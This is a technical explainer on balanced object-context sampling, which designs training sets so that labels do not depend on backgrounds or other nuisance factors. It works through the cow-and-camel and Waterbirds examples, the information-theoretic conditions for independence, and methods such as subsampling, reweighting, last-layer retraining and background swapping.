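# Balanced object-context sampling: designing training sets so that labels do not depend on nuisance factors

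## Objects, contexts and misleading signals in training data

Balanced object-context sampling selects training examples for a machine-learning model so that an object's setting carries no information about what the object is. In the usual example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can tell the animals apart quite well by the ground alone. It may then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Including each animal equally often on grass and on sand removes this shortcut.

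The *object* is the thing the label names, such as a cow, or more generally the part of the input that should determine the prediction. The *context* is the setting in which the object appears, such as the background, the viewpoint, neighbouring objects or, for a medical scan, the hospital it came from. A *nuisance factor* is any property of the input that varies but should not influence the prediction, and context is the main example. A *cell*, which many papers call a "group", is the set of all examples with one combination of object and context, such as cows on sand.

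### Why training picks up the background

In supervised learning, a developer collects inputs with their correct labels and adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss over the n examples in the sample:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction for input xᵢ gets further from the label yᵢ. The formula does not distinguish the animal from the ground under it, so the usefulness of any pixel feature for lowering the average loss depends only on how well it predicts the label in this sample.

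The usual form of the cow and camel example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019). They offered it as a thought experiment and did not train a network to classify cows and camels. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. By this definition, the link between cows and grass is spurious, but the link between cows and their shape is not.

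The thought experiment has a real precedent. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger a picture of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" in one picture, and the closest it came to "cow" in another was "mammal". These examples are anecdotal, but the main experiment was much larger. They trained a classifier on images from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new images from the same ten places and 41% of images of the same species from other places. Lighting and camera angle also change with location, so the background alone may not explain the whole increase.

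### One hundred photographs

Suppose a training set holds 100 photographs in these proportions:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45 | 5 |
| Camel | 5 | 45 |

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right on 90 of the 100 photographs without using any information about the animal itself. If the table instead had 25 photographs in every cell, the same rule would be right on 50, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

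*Average accuracy* is the share of all examples that a model gets right. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the cell where it does worst. The grass rule has 90% average accuracy on the skewed table but 0% worst-group accuracy, because it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. A developer who looked only at the average would think the classifier was fairly good.

When the training data are skewed, a model that can recognise an animal's shape can still make fewer errors by relying on the background, unless it reads the shape very accurately. Suppose it reads the shape correctly 80% of the time, whatever the background, and a photograph shows what looks like a camel on grass. In the skewed table, grass favours a cow by 9 to 1, while the shape favours a camel by only 4 to 1, so the probability of a cow is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Predicting "cow" therefore minimises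 expected errors, despite the shape. As long as the shape reading is right less than 90% of the time, the error-minimising rule uses only the background. That rule is 90% accurate on average but 0% accurate in the worst cell, whereas a rule based on shape would be 80% accurate in all four. With 25 photographs per cell, grass favours neither animal, so the error-minimising rule follows the shape.

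*Mutual information* puts a number on the strength of such a signal. It measures how many bits, on average, knowing one variable tells you about another. For label Y and context C the definition is

I(Y; C) = Σ p(y, c) · log₂ [ p(y, c) / ( p(y) · p(c) ) ]

with the sum running over all cells. In the skewed table each animal and each background has probability 0.5, so the product p(y)·p(c) is 0.25 everywhere. Each large cell contributes 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25), about 0.38 bits, and each small cell contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25), about −0.12 bits. The total is about 0.53 bits. A label that is equally likely to be cow or camel carries exactly one bit of uncertainty, so the ground alone removes more than half of it. In the table with 25 photographs per cell every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0. Label and context are then statistically independent, the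 condition that joint balancing sets out to create.

Removing the association between a label and a nuisance factor entirely requires deliberately balancing their counts. As *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out for synthetic data, a nuisance factor that is independent of the label in the population can still correlate with it in a particular sample. If a photographer tossed a coin to choose the background for each of 100 animals, the grass rule would usually be right between 40% and 60% of the time. With 10,000 animals, the range would shrink to 49–51%.

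### Shortcuts, and the tests that miss them

A *shortcut* is a prediction rule that relies on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term. The paper collected failures from vision, language and game-playing systems and argued that they had a common form, in which the rule does well on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions.

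A small demonstration used drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network learned to classify new images with the same layout. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather than shape.

At least three rules fit the training images, since a model could also classify them by shape or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The usual test cannot distinguish these rules, because developers normally split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain roughly the same correlations. If 90% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, so do about 90% of the cows in the test set. To find out which rule the model follows, developers need a test set with different proportions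 or a separate score for each cell.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

Researchers who study the problem have mostly measured it on a data set called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, with seabirds and waterfowl counting as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set 95% of each type got the matching background. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same benchmark, lists the four training cells:

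| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

These counts agree with the original description, which gives 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest cell. The rule "water background means waterbird" is right on 95% of the training images. Knowing the background removes about 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the label. The starting uncertainty is that low because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

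Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the standard way. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every cell, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst cell. So the network had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that worked reliably on new images of the same kind. The average is high partly because they weighted each cell by its share of the skewed training set, even though the test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water.

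They also stopped one run after a single pass through the data, and that network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst cell. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% and 0%, which suggests that the network learned to use the background early and the bird later, and only in part.

Exact figures vary with the training set-up. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports 91.6% average and 70.8% worst-group accuracy for standard training of the same type of network. The best method it compares reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy, so the network can learn to classify the rare combinations.

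The rare cells in Waterbirds pose two difficulties because they are a small share of the data and also contain few images. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes a variant that holds the amount of data fixed and changes only the proportions. One version has cells of 1,167, 62, 62 and 1,167 images, for a total of 2,458, and the other has 615 in each, for a total of 2,460. Predicting the label from the background is right on 95% of the skewed version and 50% of the balanced one. The two versions make the same comparison as the cow and camel tables, using real photographs of birds.

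### Why more of the same data does not help

Multiplying every cell of the skewed cow and camel table by a thousand gives 100,000 photographs, but the grass rule is still right on 90% of them and the mutual information is still 0.53 bits. A correlation that arose by chance in a small sample fades as the sample grows, but one that comes from how people collect the data stays. The larger set does contain 5,000 cows on sand instead of 5, and a model may learn more about the shape of cows from them. If the model becomes more than 90% accurate at judging by shape, shape starts to outweigh the ground when the two conflict. Until then, relying on the ground lowers the average loss as much as before.

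Web photographs mostly show objects in their usual settings, both because objects are usually found there and because search engines return typical pictures first. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) deliberately searched for objects in unusual places, with queries such as "bird indoors". They still collected 1,606 images of ships on water but only 5 of ships indoors, and 916 images of deer in forests but only 10 of deer indoors. They note that using context is not always a mistake, since people also rely on it when an object is half hidden, but they criticize models for using it even when the object is in plain view.

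An image's background can be a strong signal of its class. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that models trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, correctly classified about 40–50% of ordinary images, compared with 11% for guessing.

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether today's much larger training sets have removed this dependence on context, meaning the other objects in the picture. They scored each pair of object types by the logarithm inside the mutual-information sum, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The score is positive for pairs that appear together more often than chance (toaster and microwave), negative for pairs that do so less often (toaster and car) and zero for independent pairs. Recognition was 5 to 11 percentage points worse when an object appeared among unusual neighbours. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million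 image-text pairs, and 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion. The two models' training data differ in content as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity, but the extra data did not close the gap. Larger networks narrowed it somewhat.

Gairola and colleagues tested whether odd combinations in photographs simply make objects harder to recognize. They generated artificial scenes and asked people to list what they saw. People named the target object in 98.3% of the scenes where it stood alone and in 97.3% of those where it stood among things that never accompany it in the training photographs. A current image classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 67%.

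If more data does not remove a misleading signal, the training set needs a different mix of images. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) defines a set of objects O and a set of contexts C, where each image shows one object in one context and the label depends only on the object. Showing every object and every context at least once takes as many images as the larger set has members, while showing every object in every context takes |O| × |C| images. For 100 objects and 50 contexts, that is 100 images against 5,000. If the training set is closer to 100 images, most pairings will be missing, and the chance selection of pairings can create misleading signals of its own.

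Anyone who designs such a training set must therefore decide how often each object appears in each context and how many objects share a context. If only one of the 100 objects appears in a particular kitchen, the kitchen is enough to identify it, but a kitchen shared by ten objects still leaves ten candidates.

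## What it means for labels to be independent of context

"Independent of context" can mean several different conditions, and a training set can meet one of them while failing another. In the table below, X is the input (here a photograph), Y is its label, and Z is the nuisance factor (here the ground). X* is the part of the input that belongs to the object, f(X) is the model's output, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

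| Condition | In symbols | For cows and camels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | P(Y) and P(Z) both uniform | There are as many cows as camels, and as many photographs on grass as on sand |
| Independence of label and context | Y ⊥ Z | The ground alone does not help anyone guess the animal |
| Independence given the whole input | Y ⊥ Z given X | Someone who has the photograph gains nothing from being told the ground |
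| Independence given the object's features | Y ⊥ Z given X* | Someone who has only a cut-out of the animal gains nothing from being told the ground |
| Output independent of context within a class | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | The model treats cows on grass like cows on sand, and likewise for camels |

A developer can make totals equal, or make label and context independent, just by choosing or weighting examples. The other conditions also depend on how objects and contexts combine to form an image, and the last one depends on what the model learns.

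### Equal totals

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing the classes or the contexts separately does not make them independent. The skewed table of 100 photographs has 50 cows and 50 camels, with 50 pictures on grass and 50 on sand, yet knowing the ground still reduces uncertainty about the animal by 0.53 bits.

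Equalising the classes can even strengthen the link between label and context. One of their examples, put in terms of photographs, starts with 30 cows, all on grass, and 90 camels, 30 on grass and 60 on sand. To equalise the classes, a developer removes 60 camel photographs at random, which leaves about 10 camels on grass and 20 on sand. The share of photographs showing grass rises from half to two thirds, and the mutual information between animal and ground rises from 0.31 to 0.46 bits.

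Labels can be independent of context even when one class has more examples than another. Suppose a training set has 72 photographs of cows on grass and 18 on sand, along with 8 of camels on grass and 2 on sand. Both animals appear on grass 80% of the time, so the ground gives no information about which animal is in a photograph. A model that always answers "cow" is still right on 90% of the photographs.

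Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, separate these two problems with an identity from information theory:

H(Y | Z) = H(Y) − I(Y; Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the context, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(Y | Z) is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits for the skewed table and 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits for the table with 90 cows. Someone who sees only the ground can guess the animal correctly 90% of the time in both cases, but in the skewed table this is because the ground is informative, and in the other because most of the animals are cows. Balanced object-context sampling tries to correct both problems by making the mix of contexts the same in every class and giving the classes equal weight.

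### The jointly balanced distribution

Joint balancing acts on the combinations of label and context. If P is the distribution of the training data, Schrouff and colleagues define its jointly balanced version as

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

The fraction is a weight for each example. It is the share that the example's cell would have under independence, divided by the share it actually has. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that a cell gets a weight above 1 if it is rarer than it would be under independence, and below 1 if it is more common.

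If the labels in the skewed table were independent of background, every cell would have a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each photograph's weight is this share divided by its cell's actual share. The weight is 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, for cows on grass and camels on sand, and 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 for cows on sand and camels on grass. With these weights, a cell of 45 photographs and a cell of 5 each count as 25, which reproduces the balanced table.

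The algebra behind this is short. P(X, Y, Z) equals P(X | Y, Z) · P(Y, Z), so the denominator cancels and leaves

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z) · P(Y) · P(Z)

Balancing therefore changes how much each cell counts but leaves the mix of photographs inside a cell as it was. It also preserves the totals for each label and each context. This is easy to miss in the cow and camel table, where the totals are equal to begin with, but it shows in the Waterbirds training set:

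| Cell | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

After weighting, 74% of landbirds and 74% of waterbirds have a land background, so label and background are independent. The four cells are far from equal, and waterbirds still make up only 23% of the total. Giving all four cells the same weight also produces independence, but raises the share of waterbirds to 50%. Researchers use the word "balanced" for both designs.

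The weighting formula fails when a combination of label and context is missing from the training set. If there were no cows on sand, for example, P(Y, Z) would be zero for that combination, and no finite weight could correct for its absence. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, therefore assume "overlap", meaning that the training data include every combination that will appear later. They note that without overlap, a model cannot learn from the data how to behave on the missing combinations.

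Q may also differ from the data on which the model will be used. This matters when Z carries real information about the label and so is not a nuisance factor. Ionescu and colleagues simulated two groups of people in which an event, such as an illness, affected 13.5% of one and 10% of the other. When the higher-risk group made up a fifth of the population, training with the weights increased the model's miss rate for that group's cases by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only that number would not have noticed the increase.

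### Other names for the balanced distribution

Several papers define essentially the same distribution under different names. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call theirs the nuisance-randomised distribution. In their example, cows and penguins are equally likely to appear on grass or snow. The distribution is p(x | y, z) · p(z) · p(y), and weighting each training example by p(y) / p(y | z) converts the training data to it. In the skewed table, the weight is 0.5 / 0.9, again about 0.56, for a cow on grass and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for a cow on sand.

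The two weights are equal because P(Y, Z) = P(Y | Z) · P(Z). The second form is useful in practice because a model can estimate P(Y | Z) even when the nuisance factor is too detailed to count the examples in each cell, such as all the pixels along the border of a picture.

In a footnote, Puli and colleagues allow other choices of p(z), provided that every context keeps a positive probability. If the contexts keep their training proportions, the nuisance-randomised distribution is exactly Q. A version of Waterbirds that kept 23% waterbirds but put half of each bird type on land and half on water would also be nuisance-randomised, though it would not be Q.

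Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, call their version "unconfounded" and write it as P°. They construct it by replacing the training distribution's P(Z | Y), the mix of contexts within each class, with the overall mix P(Z). Makar and D'Amour later call P° "idealized" and, in one proof, "uncorrelated". The weights for P° are the same as those for Q. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, treat P° and the nuisance-randomised distribution as the same distribution.

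Makar and colleagues add assumptions about how images are generated. The label and the nuisance factor both affect the image, but the label does so only through features X* that can, in principle, be recovered from the image. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best possible predictor on P° uses only X* and that its expected loss stays the same however contexts are distributed within each class. Q is defined without these assumptions, so its formula alone guarantees neither result.

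The name "uncorrelated" can mislead, because zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence when a nuisance factor has more than two values. If someone photographs cows only at noon and camels equally often at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., the correlation between animal and hour is zero, even though the hour always identifies the animal.

### Balanced data with an informative mixture

A label and its context can be independent overall but dependent given the whole input. Schrouff and colleagues give an example in which Y and Z are independent fair coins, each showing 0 or 1, and the only visible feature is X = Y OR Z, which is 1 unless both coins show 0.

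In terms of photographs, take the balanced set with 25 pictures in each cell and imagine a model that can detect only whether a picture contains dark patches. Suppose that cows have them and so does grass, but camels and sand do not:

| | Grass (Z = 1) | Sand (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow (Y = 1) | Dark patches | Dark patches |
| Camel (Y = 0) | Dark patches | None |

Dark patches appear in 75 photographs, of which 50 show a cow, so a picture with dark patches has a 2/3 chance of showing one. All 50 photographs on grass have dark patches and 25 of them show cows, so the chance on grass falls to 1/2. On sand, only the 25 cows have dark patches, so the chance rises to 1. The ground alone doesn't help predict the animal, but it does once we know whether the picture has dark patches. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is 0 bits, while I(Y; Z | X) is about 0.19 bits.

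The best rule a model can form from dark patches is to answer "cow" whenever they are present. That rule is right on 75% of the photographs but wrong on every camel on grass, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even though the training set is balanced. Weighting cannot help, because every cell already has a weight of 1.

A feature like this is *entangled*: it depends on the label and the nuisance factor together, and nobody can split it into a part for each. Schrouff and colleagues suggest a bear's fur colour as a natural example, because it belongs to the animal but varies with the environment. Puli and colleagues explain the effect by treating the nuisance factor as noise in the feature. Someone who knows the nuisance factor can correct for it and so learn more about the label. Their training method, NURD, is designed to steer models away from such features.

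Independence given the whole input is not a good target for a designer. It holds automatically whenever a photograph shows either the animal or the ground unmistakably, because one of the two is then already certain and learning the other adds nothing. This is as true of the skewed table as of the balanced one. The condition can therefore hold on data that let a model use the ground as a shortcut, and it can fail on balanced data, as with the dark patches.

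### Independence given the object's features

The designer usually wants the background to make no further difference once the model has taken the animal itself into account. Balancing achieves this in the earlier example, where the shape reading is right 80% of the time on either background. If the shape looks like a camel's, the chance that the animal is actually a cow is 69% on grass and 3% on sand in the skewed table, but 20% on both under the balanced distribution Q.

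For this to work, the object must look the same across contexts within each class. Under Q, Bayes' rule gives

Q(Y | X*, Z) = P(X* | Y, Z) P(Y) / Σ_y P(X* | y, Z) P(y)

If P(X* | Y, Z) is the same for every context, Z drops out of the right-hand side, and label and context are independent given the object's features. Schrouff and colleagues prove this and add that, outside special cases, the independence should fail if P(X* | Y, Z) varies with context. Suppose dunes often hide the animals' legs, so the shape reading is right 80% of the time on grass but only 60% on sand. An animal whose shape reads as a camel then has a 20% chance of being a cow on grass and a 40% chance on sand, even with 25 photographs in every cell.

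The effects of label and context on the input can sometimes be separated. In an example by Puli and colleagues, the input consists of two numbers, y − z plus noise and y + z plus noise, where y is the label and z is the nuisance factor. Each number depends on z, but their sum is 2y plus noise. They call a summary of the input *uncorrelating* if label and nuisance factor are independent given that summary under the nuisance-randomised distribution. The sum has this property, although the full input does not. In the dark patches example, there is no second feature that could cancel the nuisance factor, and the only uncorrelating summary is one that discards the feature altogether.

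The requirement tends to fail when the features cause the label. An animal's species determines how it looks, but readers decide whether to mark a product review as helpful after reading its text. Imagine two websites on which half of the reviews are detailed and half are brief. A brief review on the stricter site has a 10% chance of being marked helpful. Detail adds 40 percentage points, and so does appearing on the more generous site. Jointly balancing marks and sites gives extra weight to unhelpful reviews on the generous site, which are mostly brief, and to helpful reviews on the strict site, which are mostly detailed. This removes the link between label and site by creating one between text and site, with detailed reviews making up about 40% of the weighted data on the generous site and 60% on the strict one.

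Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. They generated the feature and the nuisance factor independently and let both influence the label. After joint balancing, tests showed no sign of a link between the label and the nuisance factor (p = 0.34), but strong evidence of a new link between the nuisance factor and the feature (p < 0.0001).

### A model whose output ignores context within a class

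The last condition in the table, f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, describes a trained model. Makar and D'Amour call it *separation*, the term used in fairness research. A model with this property produces the same distribution of scores for cows on grass as for cows on sand, and the same holds for camels.

Separation protects a model against changes in the mix of contexts. Makar and D'Amour prove this by writing the overall loss as an average over cells. If the expected loss for cows is the same on grass and on sand, moving cows from one to the other cannot change the average. If the proportions in the skewed table flip, the grass rule's accuracy drops from 90% to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 80%. The argument assumes that the share of cows and the look of the photographs within each cell stay the same.

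Separation is easily confused with the simpler condition f(X) ⊥ Z, which fairness researchers call *independence* or *demographic parity*. Under independence, the model must answer "cow" equally often on grass and on sand. The shape rule ignores the ground, but it fails this test badly on the skewed table. It answers "cow" for 74% of the photographs on grass and 26% of those on sand, because most of the animals on grass are cows. Forcing the two rates to match would make the rule worse. On the balanced table, the shape rule answers "cow" half the time on either ground, so it satisfies independence without any change.

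Makar and D'Amour tested these ideas on 21,232 chest X-ray studies, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the nuisance factor. They selected training data in which 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary neural network did best on test images with the same proportions, but its performance fell quickly as the proportions changed. A network trained with the weights for Q, plus a penalty on differences between the sexes in its internal features, did worse on the training proportions but better on those furthest from them. The same penalty without the weights pushes a model towards demographic parity, and in this test it overcorrected.

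Balancing the data does not guarantee separation. The dark-patch rule's training data are exactly balanced, but it labels every camel on grass "cow" and no camel on sand "cow".

### Random pairing and exact balance

Choosing contexts at random still leaves some correlation by chance, as with the photographer's coin tosses. Suppose a developer takes 50 cows and 50 camels, shuffles 50 grass and 50 sand backgrounds, and assigns one to each animal. The correlation between animal and ground averages zero over many shuffles, but in a single shuffle its typical size is 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.1 for 100 photographs. A correlation of that size puts 27 or 28 cows on one of the backgrounds instead of 25, so the better of the two ground rules is right on about 55 photographs. About one shuffle in fourteen puts 30 or more cows on the same background, and only about one in six splits the cows evenly.

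Statisticians face the same problem when they assign patients to treatments. In *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments*, Morgan and Rubin (2012) recall a conversation in which Rubin asked Cochran what to do if a random allocation was badly unbalanced on an important variable. Cochran replied, "Why didn't you block on that variable?" Blocking, or stratifying, means fixing the counts in advance. For the photographs, the developer assigns 25 of the 50 cows to grass and 25 to sand, and does the same with the camels, so the correlation between animal and background is exactly zero. The developer should still choose at random which cows go on grass, so that the larger or darker ones do not all end up there.

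In the alternative that Morgan and Rubin study, the experimenter sets a limit on imbalance beforehand and reshuffles until the imbalance is within it. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (2025) states in a review of such designs that this ensures balance in the sample actually used as well as on average. With 100 photographs and two backgrounds, an exactly balanced shuffle would take about six tries on average.

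A correlation of 0.1 between two animals and two backgrounds amounts to less than 0.01 bits of mutual information, a minor problem compared with the 0.53 bits in the skewed table. Chance matters more when the same number of photographs must cover more combinations. With ten animals and ten backgrounds, 100 photographs are just enough to show every pairing once. If the developer shuffles the backgrounds instead, about a third of the pairings will not appear and others will appear two or three times, so each background will appear more often with a few animals by chance.

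Weighting can also give exact balance if the developer computes the weights from the sample's own counts, as in the Waterbirds table. Drawing a new training set at random with those weights as probabilities brings the chance differences back. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a method that finds weights by random shuffling. It shuffles the labels against the recorded contexts to make a second data set without the original link between them, then uses that set as the reference for reweighting the first. The shuffled set is used only to compute the weights. Half of the cows in it would be labeled "camel", so it would be useless as training data.

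## Ways to produce a balanced training set

A developer can balance the skewed table of cows and camels by removing photographs, repeating them, weighting them or adding new ones. All of these methods give the four cells equal weight, but the number of distinct photographs the network can learn from depends on the method.

| Route | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Distinct photographs in all four cells |
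|---|---|---|---|
| Drop examples (subsampling) | 5 of the 45 | 5 | 20 |
| Repeat examples | 45 | 5, nine times each | 100 |
| Weight the loss | 45, weight 0.56 | 5, weight 5 | 100 |
| Collect missing pairings | 45 | 5 old, 40 new | 180 |
| Make missing pairings | 45 | 5 real, 40 edited or generated | 180 |

Networks train on small random batches, so developers usually repeat rare examples by drawing them more often. Many papers call this "reweighting", the same word they use for weights in the loss. The two methods have the same effect on average, but loss weights leave the batches skewed. With 20 photographs per batch, more than a third of batches contain no cow on sand, and in the rest each one counts as much as nine cows on grass. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods and got better results from drawing examples by weight.

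### When a network can fit every example

Loss weights change the training objective to (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). A large enough network can push the loss on every photograph close to its lower bound of zero, which makes the sum close to zero for any positive weights. The weights therefore do little to favour a network that recognises cows over one that relies on the ground and has memorised the exceptions. Repeating photographs has the same weakness, because a network that has memorised a photograph also fits its eight copies.

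In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying the size of the network. They trained networks to classify celebrity portraits from CelebA as blond or not blond, with gender as the nuisance factor. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With the loss weighted so that all four cells counted equally, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images and 25.6% of the test images in the worst cell. The largest networks made no training errors, but their test error in the worst cell rose above 60%.

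In a simulation with 3,000 artificial examples, large models did better than small ones in the worst cell once all cells had the same number of examples, so model size was not harmful in itself. The proposed explanation is that a model able to fit every training example tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising. In the skewed table, a network that classifies by the ground has 10 exceptions to memorise, while one that classifies by shape with 80% accuracy has 20. Weighting or repeating photographs does not change those counts. Dropping photographs until each cell has 5 leaves the ground rule with 10 exceptions but reduces the shape rule's to 4.

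Subsampling worked better for large networks in their experiments. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small network trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst cell. On Waterbirds, reducing each of the four cells to 56 images leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

### The early comparisons

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared dropping and repeating examples on four benchmarks. Two were Waterbirds and CelebA. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the nuisance factor is the presence of words such as "never". In CivilComments, it looks for toxic comments, and the nuisance factor is any mention of certain groups of people, such as women or Muslims. The comparison included group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation),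 which shifts weight during training towards whichever cells have the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Classes balanced by repetition | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Cells balanced by repetition | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
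| Cells balanced by dropping | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes from its result on MultiNLI; on the other three benchmarks, dropping examples did slightly better on average. Dropping and repeating examples gave similar scores, but dropping was much faster and its results stayed stable in long training runs. In a small artificial example, repeating worked only if training stopped early enough, as expected from the memorisation argument.

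In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, standard training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% in the original paper. One likely reason is that they tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of images used to choose between models. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires context labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the mean scores fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Context labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training one.

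Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balanced only the data used to fit the network's last layer. The earlier layers of an image network turn a picture into numerical features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. Their method trains the whole network on the skewed data, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images for each combination of label and context. This can work because a network that relies on the background may still have features that describe the object. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

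The balanced set normally comes from the validation images. In Waterbirds, these include 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set, so some of the improvement may come from the extra rare images. The random choice of images also matters. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) retrained the last layer on a single balanced draw of 728 CelebA portraits and got only 62.8%. The original method averages over several draws and penalises large weights in the last layer.

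*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte et al., 2024) found another problem with repetition and loss weights during fine-tuning, the further training of a network that has already learned from other data. When these methods were used to balance classes, worst-group accuracy declined as training continued, in some cases until it was no better than without balancing.

### Adding the missing pairings

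Dropping, repeating or reweighting examples can't restore a pairing that is missing from the data. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed both rare cells from Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining and from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO. Both did worse than standard training, which reached 33.4%.

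The direct way to balance a training set is to collect the missing object-context pairings, by searching for them or staging them. Searching may turn up few examples, as with the five indoor ships in FOCUS. Staging is easier for small objects in a laboratory, where robotics researchers can also vary the viewpoint. The new photographs should resemble the old ones in other respects. If every photograph of a cow on sand came from the same camera, for example, a model could learn to use that camera's colours as a new shortcut.

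Making the pairings from existing images avoids a new collection. Roder and Schweighofer do this in three steps:

1. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 images. A small network learns from these to separate bird from background in the rest.
2. Another network fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
3. During training, the program pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background, after changing the bird's size, position and angle.

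The third step needs no context labels. The program picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. Nearly all waterbirds appear with water and nearly all landbirds with land, so each bird is paired with water and land backgrounds about equally often.

With both rare cells missing, swapping reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%. The next best method, which requires an exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1%. Waterbirds is a favourable test, though, because its test images are also cut-out birds on pasted backgrounds. On computer-generated pictures of vehicles in four settings, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. The gains were less consistent on generated pictures of dogs. In one of six conditions swapping made almost no difference (88.9% against 89.1% for standard training), and in the hardest it raised accuracy from 51.3%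 to 64.3%.

Accuracy depended more on how well the bird was cut out than on how well the hole was filled. Filling holes with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Including too much background with the bird did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply when the outline was so tight that parts of the bird were left in the "background".

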